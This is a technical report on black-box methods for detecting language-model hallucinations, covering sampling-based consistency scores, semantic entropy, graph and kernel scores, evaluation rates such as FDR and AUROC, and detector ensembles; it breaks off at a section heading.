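# Black-box hallucination detection for language models: consistency scores, ensembles of detectors, and what ROC and false-discovery-rate curves show about their failures

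## What a black-box detector sees and what it has to decide

Hallucination detection is the task of identifying which of a language model's answers are false. Language models write fluent, confident text even when they have the facts wrong, so a false answer usually looks just like a true one. A black-box detector uses only the text the model returns. Most such detectors ask the model the same question several times and raise a flag when the answers disagree.

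Asking a model the same question several times can expose errors that a single answer would not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of those dates would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but one who saw all three would know, without looking anything up, that at least two were wrong.

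### What counts as a hallucination

In the rest of this report, a hallucination is an answer that a model states as fact but that is wrong when checked against a reference. Kalai and colleagues use nearly the same definition, treating hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, one kind of error among several. Spelling mistakes don't count as hallucinations, and neither does "I don't know", which asserts nothing. Researchers also use the word in other senses, and a detector built for one sense can do badly on another.

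In summarisation, and wherever a model answers from a document, "hallucination" often means content that the document does not support. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text does not give this date, but it may well be true. They call an unverifiable addition like this "extrinsic" and an output that contradicts the source "intrinsic". A detector for unsupported content needs the source document and should flag the 1797 remark, whereas a detector for wrong answers should flag it only if the date is false.

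Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, try to detect a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are wrong and that also depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They distinguish confabulations from cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, and they think it unhelpful to put both under one name.

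So an answer can be arbitrary and still correct, like the sotorasib run that happens to answer G12C. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) would also count some lucky answers as hallucinations, which it calls "procedural", if every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports it. Under the definition used here, these answers are correct, so flagging one is a mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by using the term "error detection" instead.

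A consistency detector measures how arbitrary an answer is, while its evaluators grade answers as right or wrong. Arbitrary answers are often wrong, but much of the trouble with these detectors comes from answers that are consistent but wrong, or arbitrary but right.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Behind those probabilities lie the hidden states, long lists of numbers that the network computes on the way. A detector could in principle use any of this, and the usual classification goes by how much of it the detector needs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, draw the lines as follows:

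- Black-box detectors use only output text, whether one answer or several.
- Grey-box detectors also use the token probabilities, or quantities computed from them.
- White-box detectors use the internal states, such as hidden states and attention maps.

Papers draw these lines differently, so it is safer to check which inputs a method needs than to rely on its label. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) uses only two classes, white-box and black-box, and counts semantic entropy (roughly, how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings) as white-box. OpenHalDet classifies it as grey-box. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a variant of semantic entropy that needs only text, which they used on GPT-4 because it did not expose probabilities at the time.

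Most people who use a commercial model reach it through an API, an interface that takes a question from the user's program and returns text. The provider decides what else the API returns. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced the sampling approach for general model answers in *SelfCheckGPT*. They said they worked from text alone because ChatGPT's API did not return token probabilities.

Users report that some recent models still don't return token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted the API's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are token probabilities on a logarithmic scale; reasoning models produce intermediate working before they answer). The same user got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. A poster in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction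 to o1-preview. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.1 Sol offers no setting that turns reasoning off, so, judging by the error message, that model presumably returns no probabilities either. A Google user complained in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these two models return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Forum posts are weak evidence of a provider's policy, but anyone building a detector can send a single request to check whether a given model returns probabilities.

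A black-box detector may not even be able to control sampling. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values allow less probable ones. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k. A detector for that model has to work with whatever variation the provider's defaults produce.

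Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet results suggest that how much a detector loses by seeing only text depends on the model, and that the loss is clearest among the best detectors. They report AUROC, where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the black-box, grey-box and white-box families were nearly tied, averaging 66.07, 66.47 and 65.91. On Qwen3-8B, the black-box family averaged 60.56, against 64.61 for grey-box and 64.97 for white-box. Scores also varied widely within families. On Llama-3.2-3B, one white-box detector, MIND, reached 75.45, while no black-box detector scored above 69.25.

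### Why disagreement is a clue

Manakul and colleagues explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model whose training text mentions Messi many times will give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread evenly across many professions, so the word the model produces is likely to be false. A black-box user cannot see these distributions but can sample from them repeatedly. The samples mostly agree when the distribution is peaked and vary when it is flat.

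If a model puts 90% of its probability on one answer, five independent samples will all give that answer 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, all five will agree about once in 10,000 tries. Even in the first case, the samples disagree 41% of the time, so a detector that flags any disagreement will flag many answers that the model has right. The contrast is smaller when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, five coin-flip guesses agree about once in sixteen tries, and three agree about once in four.

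Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models guess instead of declining to answer, one from each stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts at the end of the first stage. They argue that later training does not fix this because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

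The assumption holds on average. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three samples per question from LLaDA 8B disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, mean disagreement was 0.41 for questions the model got wrong and 0.24 for questions it got right. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the means were 0.59 and 0.34. But the two groups overlap a great deal, so the AUROC from disagreement alone was 61 on TriviaQA and 66 on PopQA.

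If a model knows a fact, its samples will tend to agree, but agreement does not guarantee that the model knows the fact. A detector that accepts an answer because the samples agree can therefore accept a wrong one. When Darshan and colleagues asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, they got "baseball" three times, but he plays football. Tan and colleagues call such cases self-consistent errors, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. The distribution of samples can be as peaked around a wrong answer as around a right one, so a black-box detector cannot distinguish the two from the samples alone.

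### From question to flag

The whole procedure is short.

1. The user's program sends the question and receives the main answer, the one that a reader will eventually get.
2. The detector sends the same question several more times and collects the extra samples.
3. It compares the samples with the main answer, or with one another, and turns the comparison into a consistency score. Higher means more disagreement and more suspicion.
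4. It compares the score with a threshold, a number that the builder has fixed beforehand using answers of known correctness.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the detector flags the answer. Otherwise it accepts it.

Manakul and colleagues generated the main answer at temperature 0 and then drew 20 samples at temperature 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues used 10, and OpenHalDet used 5.

The simplest score is the share of extra samples that contradict the main answer, used here with a threshold of one half. Asked who composed *The Mission*, a model in the study by Darshan and colleagues gave "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". If "various" is the main answer, both extra samples contradict it, so the score is 1 and the detector correctly flags the answer (the composer was Ennio Morricone). In the baseball example, neither extra sample contradicts the main answer, so the score is 0 and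 the detector passes it, even though it is also wrong.

After the detector flags an answer, the system around it can withhold the answer, warn the user, or send the question to a search engine for better evidence. A system can also apply the procedure to units smaller than a whole answer. For instance, Manakul and colleagues score each sentence of a passage separately, and in that case "hallucination" means a false sentence.

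### Four outcomes and five rates

A detector either flags an answer or doesn't, and the answer is either a hallucination or correct, so there are four possible outcomes. By convention, the "positive" case is the one a detector looks for. Here that is a hallucination, so a "true positive" is a hallucination that the detector flags. The table uses invented numbers for a detector run on 1,000 answers.

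| | Answer is a hallucination | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 (true positive: caught) | 140 (false positive: false alarm) | 350 |
| Not flagged | 90 (false negative: missed) | 560 (true negative: rightly accepted) | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

This table gives five proportions, and people who disagree about whether a detector is good are usually quoting different ones.

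- Detection rate = flagged hallucinations ÷ all hallucinations = 210/300 = 70%. Other names are true positive rate, recall and power.
- False alarm rate = flagged correct answers ÷ all correct answers = 140/700 = 20%. The other name is false positive rate.
- False discovery rate (FDR) = flagged correct answers ÷ all flagged answers = 140/350 = 40%. It equals 1 minus precision.
- Error rate among accepted answers = unflagged hallucinations ÷ all unflagged answers = 90/650 = 14%.
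- Base rate = all hallucinations ÷ all answers = 300/1,000 = 30%.

The false alarm rate and the FDR are easy to confuse because both count the same 140 answers, but the first divides by all correct answers and the second by all flagged answers. Someone whose correct answers keep getting blocked cares about the false alarm rate, which is 20%, while a reviewer who has to read the flagged answers cares about the FDR, which is 40%. Some papers on selective answering, where a system replies only when it is confident enough, use "FDR" for the error rate among accepted answers, which would be 14% in the table.

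The base rate depends on the model and the questions. Darshan and colleagues measured 29.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and 75.5% for Dream 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They counted a question as hallucinated only when all three samples missed the right answer. Suppose the invented detector kept its 70% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate but moved to a setting where 75% of answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 525 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, so the FDR would drop from 40% to about 9%. Of the 425 accepted answers, 225 would be wrong, or 53%. The detector would be just as good at telling the two kinds of answer apart, but its flags would be far more trustworthy, and the absence of a flag would give little assurance that an answer was correct.

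Papers differ on which class is positive. Like this report, OpenHalDet treats hallucinations as positive, and it excludes answers in which the model abstains. Tan and colleagues treat incorrect answers as negative. The choice can greatly change a reported figure. In the SelfCheckGPT dataset, 73% of the sentences contain some inaccuracy, so a detector that picks sentences at random has a precision of 73% if inaccurate sentences are the positive class and 27% if accurate ones are.

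### Other signals that need only text

The alternative to repeated sampling that takes the least compute is to ask the model how confident it is and use the stated figure as the score. This needs no extra samples, but it works only to the extent that the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. In the OpenHalDet comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, it reached an AUROC of 57.99, against 67.86 to 69.25 for three methods that compare samples.

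A detector can also prompt a language model to judge whether an answer is true, using either the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Farquhar and colleagues tried the same-model version on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written, and it did worse than the text-only form of semantic entropy. Pooling several judges does not obviously help. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three different combinations of judge models scored close to or above 60% on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, but none beat the best single judge on any measure. The paper's explanation is that the judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them often repeats an error instead of correcting it.

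## Sampling answers and turning them into a score

To build a consistency score, a developer has to decide how to sample the extra answers, how to judge whether two answers agree, and how to combine those judgements into one number. Published methods differ mostly in the formula for combining the judgements. How agreement is judged often matters more, and there is evidence that the formulas have little room left to improve.

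### Drawing the samples

Temperature directly affects how much the samples disagree. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 90% of its probability to one single-token answer and 10% to another. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 99 to 1, and at temperature 2 it becomes 75 to 25. The chance that ten samples all give the favoured answer is 35% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 6% at 2, although the model itself is unchanged. A threshold set at one temperature therefore won't carry over to another. At temperature 0 every sample is the same, so all scores of this kind become useless, as *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) points out.

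Most researchers generate the main answer at or near temperature 0, because that is close to the model's default behaviour, and draw the extra samples at 1.0. Many also set top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. Li and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 in OpenHalDet. With that setting, if one token holds 92% of the probability and another holds 8%, the model never produces the second, so the samples miss some of the model's uncertainty.

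### Deciding whether two answers agree

The crudest test is whether two answers are the same string. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, include it among their scores for questions with a single short answer. They note that it penalises small differences in phrasing and is poorly suited to tasks like summarisation.

Word overlap is less strict. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in both together. With short answers, it can score a contradictory pair as more similar than a pair that agrees. "It is Paris" and "It is Rome" share two of four words and get 0.5, while "It is Paris" and "Paris" share one of three and get 0.33. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order and, as Lin and colleagues note, can miss negation.

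Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A detector can embed each answer whole and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists, or it can compare the embeddings of individual words, as BERTScore does. Embeddings can be similar for an answer and its paraphrase even when the two share few words. However, two answers that give different dates for the same birthday can also have similar embeddings because they share a topic, and a detector needs to count them as disagreeing.

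An entailment model deals with that problem more directly. It is a fairly small classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Researchers also call this task natural language inference (NLI). A detector that uses this classifier is still black-box, because the probabilities come from the developer's own model rather than the target model.

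The detector can count two answers as agreeing when one entails the other, or merely when they don't contradict each other. Lin and colleagues found that entailment worked best, and one of their examples suggests why. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These hardly contradict one another, so the model appeared fairly certain when the score was based on contradiction. With entailment, it correctly appeared uncertain, since most of the answers were poor. Across their experiments, the choice among entailment, contradiction and Jaccard similarity mattered more than the choice among their formulas.

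A detector can also ask a language model whether one text supports another, as Manakul and colleagues did with a yes-or-no prompt. GPT-3 answered yes or no 98% of the time, but the weaker models they tried could not make the comparison effectively. This option also takes the most computation, since every comparison requires another call to a large model.

### Comparing the main answer with the samples

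SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, scores each sentence r of the main answer against N sampled passages, where Sₙ is the n-th passage. It has five versions.

- BERTScore version: 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ B(r, sₙₖ), where sₙₖ is the k-th sentence of sample n and B is the BERTScore. The detector finds the closest sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
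- Entailment version: (1/N) Σₙ P(contradiction | r, Sₙ), the average probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
- Prompt version: (1/N) Σₙ xₙ, where xₙ is 0 if a language model judges that the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it judges that it doesn't, and 0.5 if the reply is neither yes nor no.
- Question-answering version: a program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample. In its basic form, the score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer.
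- N-gram version: −(1/J) Σⱼ log p̃ⱼ, where J is the number of tokens in the sentence and p̃ⱼ is the probability of the j-th token under a simple word-frequency model built from the samples and the main answer. Words that are rare in the samples raise the score, which has no upper limit.

The entailment version discards the neutral probability and rescales the other two to add up to 1. If the classifier gives a sample 92% neutral, 6% contradiction and 2% entailment, the sample counts as a 75% contradiction even though it has almost nothing to do with the sentence. This matters most for long passages, where a sample may leave out the fact being checked.

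Bouchard and Chauhan's non-contradiction score is similar, but it keeps the neutral class, works on whole answers and averages the contradiction probability over both directions. Their scores express confidence, so higher means safer, and anyone using their software has to reverse the sign to match the convention here.

### Scoring the samples as a set

Other scores ignore the main answer and measure how spread out the samples are. Suppose a detector draws ten samples for one question. Six give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third.

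The simplest measure is the share of pairs that disagree. Ten samples form 45 pairs. The group of six contains 15 agreeing pairs and the group of three contains 3, so 18 pairs agree and 27 disagree, a share of 0.60.

Mean pairwise distance applies the same idea to graded similarities. The detector fills a ten-by-ten table P with the entailment probability between each pair of samples, then computes 1 − mean(P). *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole table, including the diagonal, where each answer is compared with itself. In the example, 46 of the 100 entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 0.54, whereas excluding the diagonal gives 0.60. When the number of samples is fixed, including the diagonal doesn't change how the score ranks questions, but it does change where a threshold should go.

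Lexical similarity averages the Rouge-L overlap between pairs of answers. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that two answers contain in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is 1 minus the average, so that a higher score means more suspicion. This method needs no second model, but it treats a paraphrase as a disagreement.

Semantic entropy sorts the samples into groups by meaning and then measures the spread over the groups. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The text-only version, which they call discrete, takes each group's share of the samples as its probability:

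SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, with pₖ = (samples in group k) ÷ (all samples)

For the example, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when all samples share a meaning and reaches its maximum, which is ln 10 = 2.30 for ten samples, when no two do. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.39 here.

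The standard version of semantic entropy uses the model's token probabilities, so it is not black-box. It multiplies the token probabilities in each sampled answer to get the answer's probability, then adds up the answer probabilities within each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version and the black-box version performed about equally well.

The grouping step can also fail. In one example, a model was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

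Lin and colleagues avoid hard groups by treating the samples as a network. Each sample is a node, and the link between two samples has a weight w between 0 and 1, the average of their similarity in the two directions. Let W be the table of weights, I the identity matrix, m the number of samples, and D a diagonal table that holds each sample's total weight, its "degree". They then compute the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ reveal how many clusters the network has. This gives three scores:

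- Eigenvalue score: Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ), a graded count of the number of meanings.
- Degree score: 1 − (Σ Dⱼⱼ)/m², the average distance between samples.
- Eccentricity: the detector uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the samples, then takes the square root of the summed squared distances from their centre.

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the eigenvalue score is the number of groups, which is 3 in the example. With real similarities, it falls between whole numbers. For ten answers to a TriviaQA question about Pink Floyd, Lin and colleagues got slightly more than 2, and for a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier they got almost 6. The degree score is the same as mean pairwise distance, 0.54 in the example. Eccentricity, with one eigenvector per group, is 1.41. When similarities are all 0 or 1, the eigenvalue score and eccentricity don't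 depend on group sizes, so samples split 4, 3 and 3 would get the same values, but their semantic entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.09.

The degree approach can also give each answer its own confidence score, Dⱼⱼ/m. In this example, an answer from the largest group gets 0.6, one from the middle group gets 0.3, and the one remaining answer gets 0.1. Semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user receives. Lin and colleagues found that answer-specific scores predicted correctness better than scores for the question as a whole.

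Semantic entropy also ignores how different the groups are from each other. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, complain that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as "apple" from "house". Their score begins with a similarity table K, which they scale so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues:

KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K

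If K contains only the hard groups from the example, its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and KLE equals semantic entropy. The two scores differ when K includes partial similarities. For two samples with different meanings, semantic entropy is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If K gives the pair a similarity of one half, its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and KLE is 0.56.

KLE works from text alone. Nikitin and colleagues build its kernel, K, from the entailment network using either a heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), or a Matérn kernel, K = (2ν/κ² · I + L)^(−ν), where L is the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W. In the heat kernel, similarity spreads along the links like heat, and t controls how far it spreads. In the Matérn kernel, κ and ν control the range and the smoothness. These settings need to be chosen carefully, because if t is too large, the entropy drops to nearly zero as soon as the network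 has a few links.

The next table applies the main scores to three sets of ten samples, with all-or-nothing similarities.

| Score | Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | Groups of 9 and 1 | All ten alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that disagree | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance, diagonal included | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue score | 3 | 2 | 1 |

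Ten identical wrong answers, like the repeated "baseball" answer about Masahito Noto, get the lowest possible score on every line. No threshold can flag them without also flagging every unanimous correct answer.

### How many samples are enough

The first few samples help most. Suppose a model's true probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Three samples will all agree 24% of the time, and will then show no uncertainty at all. This happens 8% of the time with five samples and 0.6% with ten, so another ten would help little. Small samples also underestimate entropy. The true entropy here is 0.90 nats, but the average estimate from three samples is 0.53.

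When Lin and colleagues varied the number of samples for LLaMA on TriviaQA, three were enough for a large improvement over answering every question, and most scores kept improving more slowly after that. Xue and colleagues interpreted the same results as levelling off between three and five samples, but they used ten because it is the most common choice.

Using few samples also makes the score coarse. Semantic entropy can take only three values with three samples and seven with five, whereas ten samples can fall into groups in 42 ways. A builder who needs to set a threshold precisely may therefore want more samples than the average results suggest. The range of the score also changes with the number of samples, so the threshold must be reset whenever that number changes.

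Sampling extra answers adds a modest amount of time if the model can generate them in parallel. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, timed an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on one graphics processor. It took 30.9 seconds on average to generate the main answer alone and 43.3 seconds with the extra samples. A provider that charges by the token would still bill for every sample. Comparing the answers also adds computation. Checking every pair of ten samples for entailment in both directions takes 90 checks, whereas comparing one short main answer with ten samples takes ten.

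### How the scores rank

Most of these scores date from 2023 and 2024, and none has been clearly best in later comparisons. Xue and colleagues tested semantic entropy, mean pairwise distance, the eigenvalue score, eccentricity and KLE on three models and two question-answering datasets. The best-performing score varied by setting, but mean pairwise distance, KLE and the eigenvalue score were consistently strong. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that rankings varied widely between datasets, although scores based on sampling or token probabilities consistently outperformed language-model judges.

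Mean pairwise distance is a sensible default because it has no settings to tune beyond the comparison itself. Lin and colleagues' original results support this choice. The researchers measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the suspicious ones. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, random rejection gave 61.2 and perfect rejection would have given 87.0. The degree score reached 85.3, lexical similarity 80.3, and semantic entropy with token probabilities 79.2. For Llama 2, the three results were closer together and semantic entropy was highest at 94.0, followed by the degree score at 93.1 and lexical similarity at 91.7.

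The OpenHalDet results of Li and colleagues cover more types of task but fewer text-only scores. The table gives AUROC for two models.

| Task | BERTScore SelfCheckGPT: Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B | Entailment SelfCheckGPT: Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B | Lexical similarity: Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 72.9 / 62.1 | 73.7 / 62.6 | 65.7 / 59.5 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 70.0 / 54.0 | 71.3 / 67.9 | 59.9 / 55.9 |
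| Summarisation | 61.5 / 57.5 | 64.4 / 59.2 | 56.8 / 55.9 |
| Mathematics | 73.4 / 56.8 | 81.0 / 68.2 | 74.7 / 70.1 |
| Theorem-based science questions | 73.9 / 59.0 | 52.6 / 53.0 | 63.8 / 71.6 |
| Code | 67.4 / 53.2 | 55.4 / 59.3 | 62.9 / 59.5 |

The entailment version performs best on ordinary text but barely better than chance on the science questions. A plausible reason is that entailment classifiers are trained on everyday sentences, which teach them little about comparing answers that differ in a formula. Plain word overlap is the weakest of the three on question answering but the best for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and science. A score's results on trivia questions are therefore a poor predictor of its performance on code or proofs.

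Semantic entropy did worse on the same benchmark, scoring 62.5 for Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, but this was the version that needs token probabilities.

### Long answers

Scores that compare whole answers work best when each answer contains one claim. Suppose two biographies each contain ten details, and each detail has a 90% chance of matching. The chance that all ten match is only 35%, so a detector that requires full agreement would usually report a conflict even when the model is reliable on the subject. Long answers may also be cut off, because the entailment model that Xue and colleagues used processes at most 512 tokens and drops the rest.

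Regenerating a biography sentence by sentence can make a model appear to disagree with itself when it is only unsure what to mention first. Farquhar and colleagues noted that one version of a sentence might describe the person's family and the next their profession. They instead broke the biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. They asked the target model each question three times, computed the entropy over the new answers and the original claim, and averaged the result over the questions for that claim.

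This turns a long answer back into short ones, but it requires many extra model calls. The researchers extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies, or about seven per biography. With two questions per claim and three answers per question, one biography needs about 42 extra answers, plus the calls that extract claims and write questions. SelfCheckGPT takes less computation because it reuses the same sampled passages for every sentence, but it depends on those passages mentioning the same facts.

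Hallucinations in summaries remain hard to detect even with these methods. In OpenHalDet, the black-box detectors' average AUROC on summarisation was between 54.8 and 60.8 for the four main models. Two good summaries of the same article can select different points, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence that either is wrong. Some questions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, what year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 (the season) and 2018 (the date of the game) are defensible answers.

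### Reasoning models

Samples from a reasoning model can reach the same answer through conflicting reasoning. Wang and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was asked for the headquarters city of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of four outputs gave the same wrong answer, New York, but one reached it through Smith Barney, another through a company called "Smith & Nance" and the third through the advertising firm Ogilvy. A score that compares only final answers would count these three outputs as agreeing.

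Their detector, RACE, compares the working as well. A small language model first condenses each output's working into the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four numbers with equal weight:

- how strongly the sampled chains of steps contradict each step of the main chain, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer;
- the spread of the final answers, measured with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by their embeddings and multiplies each group's share by the average similarity within it;
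- how unpredictable the sampled answers are to the small model when it is given the main chain;
- the share of names and other entities in the original working that the condensed version leaves out, as a sign of speculation.

RACE gets token probabilities from the small model, so it doesn't need them from the target model. It also requires the target model's reasoning text, so it can only be used where the provider returns that text.

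Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on four question-answering datasets. RACE beat SINdex, which uses only the final answers, in 27 of the 28 combinations, by about 3.6 AUROC points on average. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 77.4 and SINdex 79.2. Condensing the working was important. On HotpotQA with the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple score based on contradictions in the raw working reached 61.2, compared with 77.6 for RACE.

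These results don't support a general claim that answer-level scores fail on reasoning models. On HotpotQA, SINdex scored between 74.2 and 78.2 for the seven reasoning models, against 73.3 for Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model answering directly. Semantic entropy with token probabilities, however, fell from 69.8 for the ordinary model to between 51.9 and 56.5 for the six reasoning models on which the researchers could run it. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT was erratic, and on DeepSeek-R1's answers to TriviaQA it scored 51.7, barely above chance, while SINdex reached 81.6. A builder who moves to a reasoning model should retest the score before concluding that detection needs the model's working.

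### A ceiling on what any formula can do

Xue and colleagues show that semantic entropy, mean pairwise distance, the graph scores and KLE can all start from the same table of entailment probabilities between samples. The formulas differ only in how they reduce that table to one number. Xue and colleagues then ask how well the best possible formula would do.

They estimated this by training a graph neural network, a type of model that takes a network of linked items as its input. For each question, the graph neural network received the entailment table and a label for whether the main answer was a hallucination, and it learned whatever rule best predicted the label. They tested it on separate data so that it could not score well by memorising the training examples. For each of Llama-2-13b-chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing formula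 performed almost as well as the trained network.

One of the paper's examples shows why there is a ceiling. Asked who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered Elkie Brooks nine times out of ten and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The mean pairwise distance was 0.183, almost exactly the 0.18 for groups of 9 and 1 in the table above. If the model had answered Chris Rea nine times and Elkie Brooks once, the entailment table would have been practically the same. A formula that uses only the entailment table must give both cases the same score. If 85 out of 100 questions with that table have correct main answers and 15 have wrong ones, a detector based on that formula must either flag all 100 or accept all 100.

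The trained network only estimates the ceiling, and a better-trained one might perform better. The experiments also cover short factual answers from models that are now old. The best formula differed between settings, so a builder needs labelled answers to find one that comes close to the ceiling for a particular model. Still, the argument about identical tables holds for any model, and it suggests that another formula for the same table is unlikely to help much.

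A better comparison method could still help, because it would change the table. An entailment model that recognised "1998" and "1 October 1998" as compatible would remove a false alarm that no formula can reliably correct afterwards. RACE improves detection by also examining the model's reasoning, which the table of answers leaves out, and Xue and colleagues add answers from a second model.

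## Combining several detectors into one

Once a detector has drawn its samples, it can calculate several scores from them with little extra computation. Researchers call a combination of scores an ensemble. An ensemble outperforms its best single score only if its scores carry some information about correctness and are wrong on different answers. Consistency scores tend to be wrong on the same answers because they all compare the same samples.

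### Why different mistakes matter

Suppose three detectors each have a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and a majority vote flags an answer when at least two of them flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the vote improves both rates, with a detection rate of 78% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and a false alarm rate of 10% (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8). If the three detectors always flag the same answers, the vote is no better than any one of them. If their mistakes are independent but each detector flags 20% of hallucinations and 20% of correct answers, voting reduces both rates to 10%, so the vote still can't distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

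Real detectors fall somewhere between these cases. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared two detectors on 500 TriviaQA questions, of which Llama-3-8B got 205 wrong. The first detector, the non-contradiction score, needs only text. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, so it needs token probabilities. Each detector's threshold was set to maximize its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. The published counts are enough to calculate how two simple combinations would have performed.

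| Rule | Hallucinations flagged (of 205) | Correct answers flagged (of 295) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction alone | 142 (69%) | 58 (20%) |
| P(True) alone | 147 (72%) | 64 (22%) |
| Flag if either flags | 170 (83%) | 93 (32%) |
| Flag if both flag | 119 (58%) | 29 (10%) |

The two detectors had 35 missed hallucinations in common, compared with about 18 if their misses had been independent. The two combined rules mostly reduce either missed hallucinations or false alarms by increasing the other, much as moving a single threshold would. Most ensembles therefore combine the detectors' scores, which hold more information than yes-or-no answers.

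### Which signal reveals which error

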